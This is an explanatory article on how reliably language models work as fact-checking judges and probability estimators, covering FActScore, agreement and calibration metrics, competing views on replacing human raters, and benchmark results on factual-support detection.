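# How reliable language models are as auditors and probability estimators

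## What a language-model auditor does and how its errors are counted

A large language model is a program trained on a great deal of text to predict what comes next in a passage. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Their output often mixes true statements with invented ones, and there is too much of it for people to check, so developers and researchers now give much of the checking to language models too. A model that does this checking is called a *judge*. A judge that decides whether a source supports a statement is also called an *auditor*, and some users want it to assign a probability to the statement as well. Researchers disagree about how far to trust these answers, and understanding their disagreement requires knowing what the judge does and how people count its mistakes.

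The idea of automating fact-checking is older than language models. *Generative Large Language Models in Automated Fact-Checking* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2024) reviews 199 papers and describes a sequence of four tasks: finding claims worth checking, retrieving evidence, verifying the claim, and explaining the result. It notes that designers generally intend these systems to support a human's decision, not to settle the truth alone. Model judges in general are no longer limited to that supporting role. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) lists current uses of their verdicts: comparing models, providing the reward signal in training, and filtering machine-written training data.

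Language models are used as auditors in large part because human checking is expensive. For *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) paid freelance fact-checkers 15 to 25 dollars an hour to check biographies written by language models. The biographies averaged 110 to 155 words, but each contained about 26 to 41 separate claims, and checking one biography cost about four dollars.

### From a biography to a score

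*FActScore* introduced the procedure that most later auditing work starts from. The procedure judges each *claim*, a short statement containing one piece of information, rather than each sentence. In ChatGPT's biographies, 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported information, so a single verdict on any of those sentences would be partly wrong.

The first step, *decomposition*, splits a sentence into claims. Min and colleagues had InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, do this for the biographies they had asked for, and then had people revise the results. The revisers split claims further in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%. In the biography of the entertainer Ylona Garcia, one sentence credits Garcia with television appearances and names three programmes. Decomposition turned that sentence into eight claims, which fact-checkers then compared with Wikipedia.

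| Claim (lightly reworded) | Label |
|---|---|
| Garcia has been in several TV shows | supported |
| Garcia has been in *ASAP* | supported |
| "ASAP" is short for All-Star Sunday Afternoon Party | supported |
| *ASAP* is a TV show | supported |
| Garcia has been in *Wansapanataym Presents: Annika PINTAsera* | not supported |
| Garcia has been in *Maalaala Mo Kaya* | not supported |
| *Wansapanataym Presents: Annika PINTAsera* is a TV show | irrelevant |
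| *Maalaala Mo Kaya* is a TV show | irrelevant |

The last two are irrelevant because they depend on claims that failed. If Garcia was not in the programme, the kind of programme hardly matters.

Claims that come straight out of a sentence often begin with "she" or "it", and a judge that receives them one at a time has to know who "she" is. Many later pipelines therefore add a step in which a model rewrites each claim so that it stands alone. The original procedure had no such step; it got by because it looked for evidence only on the Wikipedia page of the person in question. Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, show why a name may not be enough. "Ann Jansson won a medal at the European Athletics Championships" can find support on a page about a different Ann Jansson from the footballer whose biography is under review. Their remedy is to ask a model whether it knows of several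 people with the name, and if so to add one distinguishing detail, such as "the Swedish footballer". One detail is usually plenty. Add a birth date and a club, and a perfectly good source may fail to support the claim merely because it leaves out the birth date. The Garcia example has a small version of the same trap: rewriting "she has been in *ASAP*" as "Ylona Garcia has been in the TV show *ASAP*" quietly packs two of the eight claims into one. (Decomposition causes errors of its own, which matter most once other steps build on the verdict.)

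To find evidence for a claim, the automated version of *FActScore* splits the subject's page in the April 2023 English Wikipedia into passages of up to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) and retrieves the five that best match the claim. The evidence available to the judge depends heavily on which page is searched. The Wikipedia article on the newspaper *Românul* lists Zamfir Arbore among its staff, but Arbore's own article does not, so one annotator marked the claim that he was on the staff as unsupported.

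The judge then receives the passages, the claim and the question "True or False?". If the model's next-word probabilities are available, the verdict is whichever of the two words is more probable. When a company kept those probabilities hidden, Min and colleagues looked for either word in the reply.

Last, the verdicts go into an average. For one response the score is

score = (number of claims the source supports) / (number of claims),

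and a model's overall FActScore is the mean of this over all the prompts it answered. The Garcia sentence has four supported claims out of eight, so it scores 50%. The irrelevant claims stay in the denominator. One can see this from the published totals for ChatGPT: 50.0% of labels were "supported" and 14.2% stood for refusals to answer, and 50.0 divided by the remaining 85.8 gives the 58.3% that Min and colleagues report.

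The score assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the source does not contradict or repeat itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, makes the same assumptions. Biographies checked against Wikipedia come fairly close to meeting them, but pairs of human fact-checkers who labelled the same biographies still disagreed on some claims. They agreed on 96%, 90% and 88% of labels, depending on which system had written the text, and Min and colleagues attributed about 70% of the disagreements to debatable claims. One such claim is "Gerhard Fischer is an inventor". The title of Wikipedia's article calls Fischer an inventor, but the article explains that somebody else had invented the metal detector decades earlier. A judge that agrees with one fact-checker 90% of the time may therefore be doing about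 as well as a second fact-checker would.

The score does not count omissions, so a model that says little or declines the hard questions can look very accurate. A claim marked "unsupported" may also still be true. Min and colleagues took 30 claims about little-known people that Wikipedia did not support and searched the whole web for evidence. They found support for three, including one that gave the title of a memoir.

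### What goes into a judge and what comes out

The procedure above is *grounded judging*, in which the judge sees the source or retrieved evidence. In *closed-book judging*, it has only the claim and whatever the model absorbed in training. Min et al. compared the two using models available in 2023. Human fact-checkers gave InstructGPT's biographies a score of 42.5%. ChatGPT gave them 82.1% as a closed-book judge and 47.6% with Wikipedia passages in the prompt. Newer models have absorbed more knowledge, but the underlying problem remains. You et al. describe the ordinary judge as a function of the text under review and the context supplied with it. If the deciding fact is in neither, the verdict has to come from the model's prior beliefs. Their example is a drug dosage that has to match current prescribing information. The remedy they survey is a judge that can run the code, open the file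 or search for the guideline.

Some judges get a *reference answer*, an answer somebody believes to be correct, instead of a source. A prompt in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) instructs the judge to compare the assistant's answer with the reference and identify mistakes before giving a rating from 1 to 10.

That prompt is for *single-answer* judging, in which the model judges each text separately. In *pairwise* judging, the model receives two texts and picks the better one. Auditing is nearly always single-answer, because whether a claim is supported does not depend on how it compares with other claims. Much of the research on bias in judges uses pairs, and its results do not necessarily apply to single-answer judging. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs-as-Judges*, point out that a judge may score one answer 5 and another 4, yet prefer the second when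 it compares them directly. It may also prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C.

An auditor can output a verdict or a probability. A verdict carries less information, because a claim the model rates 51% likely to be supported and one it rates 98% likely are both labeled "supported". With a probability, the user can choose the threshold below which claims are flagged, such as 0.5 or 0.9. Raising the threshold catches more unsupported claims but also causes more false alarms, so an error rate describes an auditor at a particular threshold.

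A user can get a probability from the model's internal numbers for the words "True" and "False", or ask the model to write one down. Neither method guarantees that answers given a probability of 80% will be right 80% of the time. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) explains that language models learn to predict text and then to produce answers that people prefer, and neither kind of training requires their probabilities to be accurate in this way.

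A *decision model* takes a text, a question and a list of permitted answers, and returns a probability for each answer without writing any text. In the example in *GLiDE* (2026), a parcel has arrived damaged, and the model should return 0.64 for a refund, 0.21 for a replacement, 0.11 for escalating the case and 0.04 for asking for more information. TypeSafe released one such model, Jev, on 15 September 2026. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) reviews the many studies that soon followed. Five weeks after Jev's release, OpenAI announced the general release of a comparable service in *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026).

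### Counting wrong verdicts

Suppose a judge checks 1,000 claims, and the source does not support 200 of them. The judge's *detection rate*, the share of unsupported claims that it flags, is 80%, so it flags 160 of the 200. Its *false-alarm rate*, the share of supported claims that it wrongly flags, is 10%, so it also flags 80 of the 800 supported claims.

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
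|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Supported claims | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

The judge flags 240 claims and is right about 160 of them. The *precision* of its flags, the share that are correct, is two in three. A person who checks all the flagged claims will find that one in three was flagged wrongly.

The simplest summary is raw agreement, the share of claims the judge labels correctly. The judge is right on 160 + 720 = 880 claims, or 88%. That is only 8 percentage points better than a program that passes every claim, which scores 80% because it is right on all 800 supported claims.

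*Balanced accuracy* removes this advantage by averaging the share of unsupported claims that the judge flags (80%) and the share of supported claims that it leaves alone (90%), which gives 0.85. A judge that flags nothing gets 0% and 100%, for a balanced accuracy of 0.5, the same as coin-flipping would get on average.

*Cohen's kappa* deals with the problem differently, by subtracting the agreement one would expect by chance. The judge flags 24% of claims, and 20% are unsupported. If its flags fell at random, flag and lack of support would coincide on 0.24 × 0.20 = 4.8% of claims, and pass and support on 0.76 × 0.80 = 60.8%. Chance alone would therefore produce 65.6% agreement. Kappa is the part of the remaining distance that the judge covers:

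kappa = (0.88 − 0.656) / (1 − 0.656) ≈ 0.65.

For the do-nothing judge, observed and chance agreement are both 80%, and kappa is 0.

Min and colleagues also use F1, which is twice the product of precision and detection rate, divided by their sum. Here, F1 is 0.73.

These measures all concern single verdicts. Someone who wants only the average, a model's FActScore, can instead measure how far the judge's estimate is from the true score. The judge in the table passes 760 claims and so reports 76%, when the truth is 80%. If its false-alarm rate were halved to 5%, it would miss 40 unsupported claims and wrongly flag 40 supported ones. Its estimate would then be exactly right even though 80 verdicts were wrong, so a good average is weak evidence about any particular verdict. Min and colleagues found the same effect in real judges. ChatGPT was better than a small open model at validating individual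 claims, but most of its mistakes were too lenient, so they added up. The small model, combined with a second method, made mistakes that largely cancelled, and it came closer to the true score for two of the three systems. In their table, random labels, which put every system at 50%, were closer to InstructGPT's true score (7.5 points off) than the small model working from retrieved passages alone (14.1 points off).

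Suppose the same judge checks text from a better writer, where only 20 of 1,000 claims are unsupported. It still catches 80% of those, or 16, and wrongly flags 10% of the 980 supported claims, or 98. Of its 114 flags, 14% are correct.

| | 200 unsupported | 20 unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 240 | 114 |
| Flags that are right | 160 (67%) | 16 (14%) |
| Unsupported claims missed | 40 | 4 |
| Raw agreement | 88% | 89.8% |
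| Raw agreement if everything passes | 80% | 98% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| F1 | 0.73 | 0.24 |
| True score | 80% | 98% |
| Score the judge reports | 76% | 88.6% |

The judge's error rates are the same, but there are now 980 supported claims it could wrongly flag and only 20 unsupported claims it could correctly flag. It wrongly flags a tenth of the supported claims, or 98, and correctly flags four fifths of the unsupported ones, or 16. For this judge, false alarms and correct flags are equal in number when about 11% of claims are unsupported. Below that, most flags are false alarms. For the two to be equal when 2% of claims are unsupported, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 1.6%.

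So as the audited models improve, a judge of fixed quality raises more false alarms for each real error, and a person who finds six for every real error may reasonably stop checking. The flags are still useful, since 14% of flagged claims are unsupported, seven times the rate among all claims, and only four of the 886 claims that pass are unsupported. Whether that is good enough depends on how bad a missed error is compared with a wasted check.

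The arithmetic assumes that the two rates stay the same when errors become rare, but they may not. A strong writer's mistakes are probably harder to spot than a weak writer's, in which case the detection rate would drop too and the auditor would perform worse than calculated.

From the first case in the table to the second, raw agreement rose slightly, kappa fell by two thirds, and balanced accuracy did not change. A kappa from a test set in which 20% of the claims are bad therefore cannot be compared directly with a kappa from one in which 2% are.

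### Scoring probabilities

If the judge returns probabilities, they can be wrong even when every claim falls on the correct side of the cutoff. A judge has good *calibration* if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, the source should support 80% of the claims to which the judge gives an 80% chance of being supported. Calibration can be assessed only over a batch of claims.

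Here is a batch of 100 claims, sorted by the probability of support that the judge gave.

| Stated probability | Claims | Actually supported | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 40 (0.8) | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 18 (0.6) | 0 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 8 (0.4) | 0.2 |

*Expected calibration error* is the average gap, with each group weighted by its share of the claims. Here it is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.09, where zero is perfect. In practice the probabilities take many values, so the analyst has to sort them into ranges first, and the result depends on the ranges. If all 100 claims go into a single group, the average stated probability is 0.67 and the supported share is 0.66, so the error falls to 0.01. This happens because the judge's probabilities are too high at the top of the scale and too low at the bottom, and these errors largely cancel when averaged together.

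If 66% of the claims in a batch are true, an auditor that gives every claim a probability of 0.66 has zero calibration error, but its probabilities don't show which claims are more likely to be true.

The *Brier score* penalizes this. It is the average, over the batch, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the source supports the claim, 0 if it does not), so lower is better. A probability of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the claim is supported and 0.81 if it is not, while 0.5 scores 0.25 either way. The judge in the table scores 0.213, slightly better than the perfectly calibrated constant 0.66, which scores 0.224. Correcting the judge's three values to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, to match the frequencies, would improve its score to 0.200. Most of the remaining error comes from the judge's inability to sort the claims more finely, which relabelling its numbers cannot fix.

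When errors are rare, the Brier score can make an auditor look better than it is, much as raw agreement can. If 2% of claims are unsupported, an auditor that gives every claim a 0.98 probability of being supported gets a Brier score of about 0.02, close to the perfect score of 0. A Brier score therefore means little unless it is compared with the score for that constant estimate.

They can also spoil calibration that used to be good. Suppose the judge from the previous section attaches to every flag a 67% probability that the claim is unsupported. That is exactly right for the first thousand claims, but the correct figure for the second thousand is 14%, and a flagged claim may contain nothing to show which batch it came from. Something similar happened in one of the studies of Jev that Tang and Zheng review, on detecting alignment failures in models. Expected calibration error was 0.047 with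 all the benchmarks pooled, but the median for individual benchmarks was 0.168. The average probability was above the actual failure rate on some benchmarks and below it on others, and pooling hid most of these differences.

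## Three views of how far a model's verdict can be trusted

Researchers hold three views on whether errors like these make a judge unfit for use. Those who hold the *replacement* view compare the judge with the person who would otherwise do the checking, and conclude that a good judge can take that person's place. On the *correction* view, people can rely on a judge once they have measured how far off it is. On the *circularity* view, a favourable verdict may prove little without outside evidence, because language models learn from much the same text and one model may overlook the mistakes that another tends to make.

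### Replacement: the judge as a substitute rater

The best-known evidence for replacing human judges with models dates from 2023. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng and colleagues had six chat models answer 80 two-part questions on subjects from creative writing to mathematics. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, and 58 people, most of them graduate students, compared the answers in pairs. GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time, and two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. These figures exclude ties and cases in which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places. With both included, agreement was 66% and 63%, against 33% for random verdicts.

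A model can agree with people more often than they agree with one another if it picks the majority's favourite more often than they do. Suppose each person picks the majority's favourite nine times in ten, independently of the others. Two people then agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A judge that picks the majority's favourite 94% of the time agrees with each of them 85% of the time. GPT-4's results are therefore about what one would expect from a rater slightly closer to the consensus than most, but they could also arise if the judge and the people shared a weakness, such as a bias towards long answers.

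When raters disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues also showed them its reasoning. The raters found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. Some had presumably missed something, but others may just have deferred to a fluent explanation, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these cases.

All this concerned which answer people preferred, and reasonable people differ on that. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) tested the replacement view on factual support in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*. TREC is a yearly competition for search systems, and 45 entries in this part of it answered questions with citations. Human assessors and GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, read a sentence and the first passage it cited, then labelled the support as full, partial or none. On 6,742 pairs that people labelled without seeing GPT-4o's label, they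 agreed with it 56% of the time. On another 4,165 pairs, people could see GPT-4o's label before choosing, and agreement rose to 72%. The rise may be due as much to the label's influence on people as to the model's accuracy.

The 56% match is hard to interpret because the humans were not clearly right when they disagreed with GPT-4o. For example, one sentence described the singer Taylor Swift as growing "less naive and more discerning", and the cited passage quoted a source who called her "way less naive". The human assessor marked the sentence as having no support, while GPT-4o marked it as having partial support, which seems the better answer. When another person re-assessed 537 randomly sampled pairs, the new labels agreed more with GPT-4o's (Cohen's kappa of 0.27) than with the first assessor's (0.07). Thakur and colleagues conclude that model judges can be a reliable alternative to people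 for this task. Neither kappa is high, though, so the comparison lowers confidence in the human labels more than it raises confidence in GPT-4o's.

In the pairs assessed from scratch, people found no support in 35% and GPT-4o in only 18%. If the people were even roughly right, GPT-4o missed many of the unsupported sentences an auditor should catch. It still ranked the competing systems in much the same order as the human assessors did, which a lenient judge can do if it is about equally lenient to all of them. The rank correlation was above 0.79, so, ties aside, the two rankings agreed on the order of about nine in ten pairs of systems.

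*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) sets a pass mark for replacing human annotators with a model, which agreement rates alone do not provide. A researcher has at least three people label the same 50 to 100 items, then sets one person aside and checks, for each item, whether the model or that person better matches the others. Ties count for both. Because people cost more, the model gets an allowance. Suppose the model does at least as well as the person on 85% of items, and the person does at least as well as the model on 90%. An allowance of 10 points lowers the person's score to 80%, so the model beats that person if the remaining difference is statistically significant. The researcher repeats this for every person, and the model passes if it beats at least half of them.

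Calderon and colleagues tried six models and four ways of prompting on ten datasets, and on nine of them at least one model passed with at least one prompt. This is a conditional form of the replacement view, in which a particular model with a particular prompt may replace people on a particular task after it has passed. The test measures how closely a model's labels match other people's, so it would penalise a model that was right where most of them were wrong. It also requires collecting some human labels first.

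Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, object to using human labels as the standard and instead test whether a judge is consistent. They give it six answers to a question and have it compare all 15 pairs, each in both orders. A sound judge should prefer the same answer in either order, and its preferences should fit into a single ranking. On hard questions, where one model had written all six answers, the best judges (Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5) were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of cases. People were inconsistent on about a third of pairs in complex tasks. They also took 10.4 minutes on average for one hard comparison, so comparing all 15 pairs would take a person about two and a half hours.

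This supports the replacement view's claim that people are expensive and erratic raters, but not its claim that a steadier rater is more accurate. A judge that always picked the longer answer would pass every consistency test. Feng and colleagues respond that their scores have a correlation of about 0.8 to 0.9 with results on two established tests of judges. However, one of those tests, LLMBar, relies on the human labels they set out to avoid.

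Some supporters now want models to replace human assessors only in part. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026), which concerns judging whether documents are relevant to a search, proposes as a long-term aim that models decide the cases where their confidence is high and people decide the rest. How well this works depends on how reliably a model's confidence indicates whether it is right.

### Correction: the judge as an instrument

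Statisticians argue that a biased model judge is still usable if its bias is known. Their main tool is *prediction-powered inference*, which Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, credit to Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), noting an equivalent method from 2018. The judge marks a large batch of items, and people mark a small random sample of them. The analyst calculates the difference between the judge's average and the people's average on the sample, then shifts the judge's overall score by that amount. For the imaginary judge that reported a score of 76% when the true figure was 80%, a large enough human sample would show that it scores about 4 points too low, and the analyst would add those points.

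This method works even if the judge is biased or worse than a person. But it corrects only the average, so it is much better suited to comparing two models than to checking a particular article before publication.

The correction also has to fit the text under review. For the better writer, the same imaginary judge's score was 88.6% when the true score was 98%, so adding the same 4-point correction would give only 92.6%. An analyst who had measured the two error rates separately could still recover the true score, provided the rates were the same for both writers.

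Google's guidance of October 2026 on auditing judges belongs mostly to this camp. As Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, Google recommends three kinds of check:

- Run the judge several times on the same output. Large swings in the score suggest that the marking instructions are too vague.
- Compare the judge with human experts, using measures that correct for chance, because a lenient judge can do well on raw agreement.
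- Use more than one judge. Separate judges can each score one quality, such as accuracy or tone, so that polished writing does not raise the mark for accuracy. At least two different models should also score the same output, so that a growing gap between them can alert the team to a problem.

Google makes these recommendations because judges are, in its words, "subjective models with their own distinct biases". *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), a study of 21 judges, supports the second recommendation. It found that raw agreement, the usual test of a judge, systematically overstates the judge's ability to tell good answers from bad.

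Developers can improve the judge before measuring its remaining errors. Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)*, another Google guide, has developers revise the judge's instructions until its verdicts consistently match human ones, then test it on new inputs. The new inputs matter because instructions repeatedly revised against the same examples may work only on those examples.

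AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, by researchers at the National University of Singapore, describes a statistical correction built on human labels for the output of five models. The work took about 200 hours. The correction's largest error was 1.2%, compared with 2.8% for the best method of combining 14 judges' votes. That much work may be worthwhile for a company that tests models every month, but it is clearly too much for someone who wants to check one report.

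### Circularity: the judge as a relative of the writer

Dorner and colleagues describe the correction method to argue that it has limits. Their argument includes a proof about a judge that marks other models by comparing their answers with its own. Suppose the judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Model A gets the same 80 right, plus 10 of the remaining 20, and Model B gets all 100 right.

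| | Answers that are correct | Answers the judge marks correct |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 90 |
| Model B | 100 | 80 |

The judge marks B wrong on the 20 questions where B is right and the judge is mistaken. It marks A wrong on only 10 of these, because on the other 10 A makes the same mistake as the judge. B therefore comes second despite answering every question correctly, even though the judge grades 80 of each model's 100 answers correctly. Adding more questions does not cancel out errors that favour one model and penalise another.

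The reversal depends on there being only two possible answers, so that any two wrong answers must match. If A and the judge always chose different wrong answers, both models would score 80, which is less misleading than a reversal but still doesn't show which model is better. The example also assumes that the better models are right wherever the judge is right. Dorner and colleagues cite evidence that this is roughly true of real classifiers, because one that is better overall tends to do at least as well on almost every question.

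A judge that usually agrees with the truth can still rank models wrongly. Dorner and colleagues point out that a judge that is right 85% of the time could, in the worst case, score one model 15 points too high and another 15 points too low, while leading models often differ by only a few points.

The problem gets worse when evaluation is circular, meaning that developers use a judge to build the system it will later evaluate. If a search engine uses a language model to rank its results, a similar model will probably rate that ranking highly. Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, report that model judges are biased towards search systems built on language models. *Insider Knowledge* (2026) summarises work by Clarke and Dietz, who found that an automatic judge called UMBRELA became unreliable under circular conditions. Adding more judges may not help either. Podkopaev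 (2026), in *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated, because a judge that mostly repeats another adds little information.

The argument is strongest when judging is closed-book. When the judge can see the source, a shared blind spot matters only if both models misread the same passage in the same way. That can happen, but it is a narrower concern than both models having learned the same falsehood.

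A small experiment by Zheng and colleagues suggests that a model can become a better judge without outside evidence. They asked GPT-4 to grade answers to ten mathematics questions, showing it the answers in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 trials. In at least one case, it could solve the problem when asked separately, but reading the wrong answer had misled it. Telling it to work out its own solution before grading reduced the failures to 6, although it often copied the mistake it had been shown. Failures fell to 3 when GPT-4 solved the problem in a separate query and was then given that solution as a reference answer, even though this added no outside information. Ten questions and one model from 2023 are limited evidence, but some errors that seem to come from a weakness shared by the judge and the model it grades may instead come from the judge being influenced by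 the answer it reads, which is easier to fix.

### Common ground and disputed facts

In practice, each of the three camps concedes a good deal to the others. Zheng and colleagues, who argued for replacement, also documented GPT-4's tendency to favour whichever answer came first, and Calderon and colleagues require people to label a sample before a model replaces anyone. Supporters of correction accept that a model should do most of the marking, as the replacement camp wants, and that its judgments are not neutral, as the circularity camp insists. Dorner and colleagues grant that correction works and gives unbiased estimates, but they object that it saves little human labour when the judge is no better than the model it judges. They did see larger savings when a leading model judged much weaker ones. This fits Zheng and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time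 when two models were close in quality, and almost always when they were far apart.

The remaining dispute is largely factual. The replacement view holds only if judges catch unsupported claims about as often as a careful person would, without many more false alarms. Correction can work with a worse judge. Both are harder to rely on if models favour their own output, because the error then depends on who wrote the text, and a correction measured on one writer will be wrong for another. Google's advice to compare two models works best if different judges make different mistakes. If they mostly fail on the same claims, their agreement is poor evidence that the claims are sound, and the case for human labels gets stronger. Whether correction is worth the money then depends on how many labels it needs and how soon they go out of date.

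Other disputes concern what people do with the verdicts. An error that barely changes an average may still do damage if a later step treats the verdict as settled. Handing doubtful cases to people works only if the judge's probabilities distinguish them from safe ones. Splitting a text into claims, or asking the same question several times, adds to the cost because it takes more queries. The extra queries can average out the judge's random errors, but if the judge is consistently wrong on a point, they will mostly return the same wrong answer.

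## Can a judge tell supported claims from unsupported ones?

Many studies of judges measure how often a judge and a person agree on which of two answers is better, not how well the judge catches unsupported claims.

### Agreement with people

In March and April 2026, Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models on three sets of paired answers. MT-Bench, which Zheng and colleagues built in 2023, records which of two chat answers people preferred. JudgeBench has 350 items labeled by correctness rather than preference. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer.

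On MT-Bench, every judge's Cohen's kappa was about 34 to 41 points below its raw agreement. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, at only 0.51, although it agreed with people 84.9% of the time. Chance agreement, which Norman and colleagues give as the reason for the gap, can explain only part of it. If random verdicts match people a third of the time, as they assume, then 84.9% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.77. Ties probably account for most of the rest. The raw figure leaves out every comparison that people called a tie. If kappa includes those comparisons, seldom declaring a tie lowers a judge's kappa but not its raw agreement. On RewardBench, which has no ties, the average gap was 10 points.

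The judges' rankings also differed between test sets. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, came fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. MT-Bench barely separates the judges, with kappas from 0.38 to 0.51, compared with 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench. Across three successive OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, judges became much better at recognising correct answers (0.31, 0.49 and 0.61 on JudgeBench) but came little closer to people's preferences (0.45, 0.45 and 0.46 on MT-Bench).

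Newer models may not be better judges of open-ended work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had models choose between proposals for AI safety research. Over 92 pairs, the best model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 for *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, and two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. Random guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so the test is too small to rank these models, but the results don't suggest that the newer ones have improved.

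Norman and colleagues also found that a judge can give almost the same verdicts each time it is run and still be biased toward answers in one position. Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.992, where 1 is perfect. Yet when it saw every pair in both orders, it chose the answer in the same position about 69% of the time. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 0.988 and about 63%. Running a judge several times, as Google recommends, cannot reveal this bias. Norman and colleagues switched off the step-by-step reasoning that some of the models normally do before answering, and the results might differ with it on.

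Some judges agree with people as closely as people agree with one another. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 27 of 54 judges reached that level on 1,994 items, where pairs of human annotators had an average kappa of 0.80. The significance of this agreement depends on which items the judge gets wrong. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, point out that researchers often pool several people's ratings into one label, which hides whether those people were unanimous or split. They recommend grouping items by how far people agreed, then comparing the judge in each group with a person whose rating was left out of the pool. A judge that disagrees with a split panel may be doing no worse than another person would, but disagreement with a unanimous panel can't be explained that way.

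### Scores on factual support

Auditing is a narrower task than choosing the better of two answers. Researchers usually test it with LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 datasets. Each item has a document, a claim, and a human label for whether the document supports the claim. According to LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, the test covers only grounded judging, in which the judge is given the document.

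The score is the balanced accuracy on each dataset, averaged over the 11. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that the best published score in mid-November 2026 was 0.795, by nimble-v4-max. Decision models held the top five places, all within about a point of each other. Hobbs and Hinson's own product, GauntletScore, combines the verdicts of three models and also scored 0.795. The uncertainty around that score is about two points wide, so the order of the leaders means little. Progress has also been slow, since the best judge tested in *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) had already scored 0.774.

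Balanced accuracy combines two rates that matter separately to a user. Averaged over the datasets, GauntletScore caught 77% of unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 18% of supported ones. One of its decision models, used alone, caught 67% and wrongly flagged 11%. If 100 of 1,000 claims were unsupported, GauntletScore would catch 77 of them and wrongly flag 163 supported claims, so about a third of its flags would be right. The decision model would catch 67 and wrongly flag 98, so two fifths of its flags would be right.

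These averages conceal large differences between kinds of text:

| Dataset | Decision model: unsupported claims caught | Decision model: false alarms | GauntletScore: unsupported claims caught | GauntletScore: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN (news summaries) | 37% | 3% | 58% | 5% |
| TofuEval-MediaSum (dialogue summaries) | 47% | 2% | 58% | 9% |
| ExpertQA (answers to experts' questions) | 51% | 30% | 60% | 40% |
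| LFQA (long answers to questions) | 75% | 5% | 89% | 10% |
| RAGTruth (answers from retrieved passages) | 79% | 7% | 91% | 15% |
| WiCE (Wikipedia sentences) | 83% | 12% | 93% | 29% |

The decision model caught five in six of the unsupported Wikipedia sentences but just over a third of the faulty news summaries. On ExpertQA, every leading system scores between 0.59 and 0.61, not far above chance. Someone auditing a new kind of text therefore cannot infer the likely error rates from the leaderboard.

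Some of the judges' apparent errors are errors in the labels. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) ran four models on 1,749 items, most of them from LLM-AggreFact. They selected 344 items on which a model had disagreed with the human label and three other model judges had found the model's reasoning sound. Two of the researchers reviewed each item and concluded that 117 labels were wrong, 159 items were ambiguous, and the model was wrong on the other 68. One ambiguous item depends on knowing that "United" and the "Red Devils" are the same football club.

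Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous items raised every judge's score. OpenAI's o1 rose from 72.7 to 85.4 on macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims. It also overtook MiniCheck, a small model trained for this task, which fell from second place to fifth. The true rise is probably smaller, because Seo and colleagues reviewed only labels that differed from at least one of four models' answers, so they missed any wrong label that all four models matched. The reviewers initially agreed with each other on only 52% of items.

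News summaries were the worst affected. In the sample from AggreFact-CNN, the clean-up reduced the number of unsupported items from 47 to 21. Hobbs and Hinson report their largest lead on this dataset. The full test has only 57 unsupported items, so doubtful labels could account for much of that lead.

### Which errors get through

Two judges with similar scores may flag quite different claims as unsupported. Godbole and Jia compared five judges on the 11 datasets of LLM-AggreFact (14 after they split one into four). Two of the judges, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a small model trained for the task, had average scores of 0.762 and 0.774. But on five of the 14 datasets, the two agreed on fewer than half of the claims that either one flagged. On ExpertQA, GPT-4 Turbo accepted 68% of supported claims and caught 53% of unsupported ones, while for Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B the two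 figures were nearly reversed. A developer looking for a system's errors would therefore get a different list from each judge.

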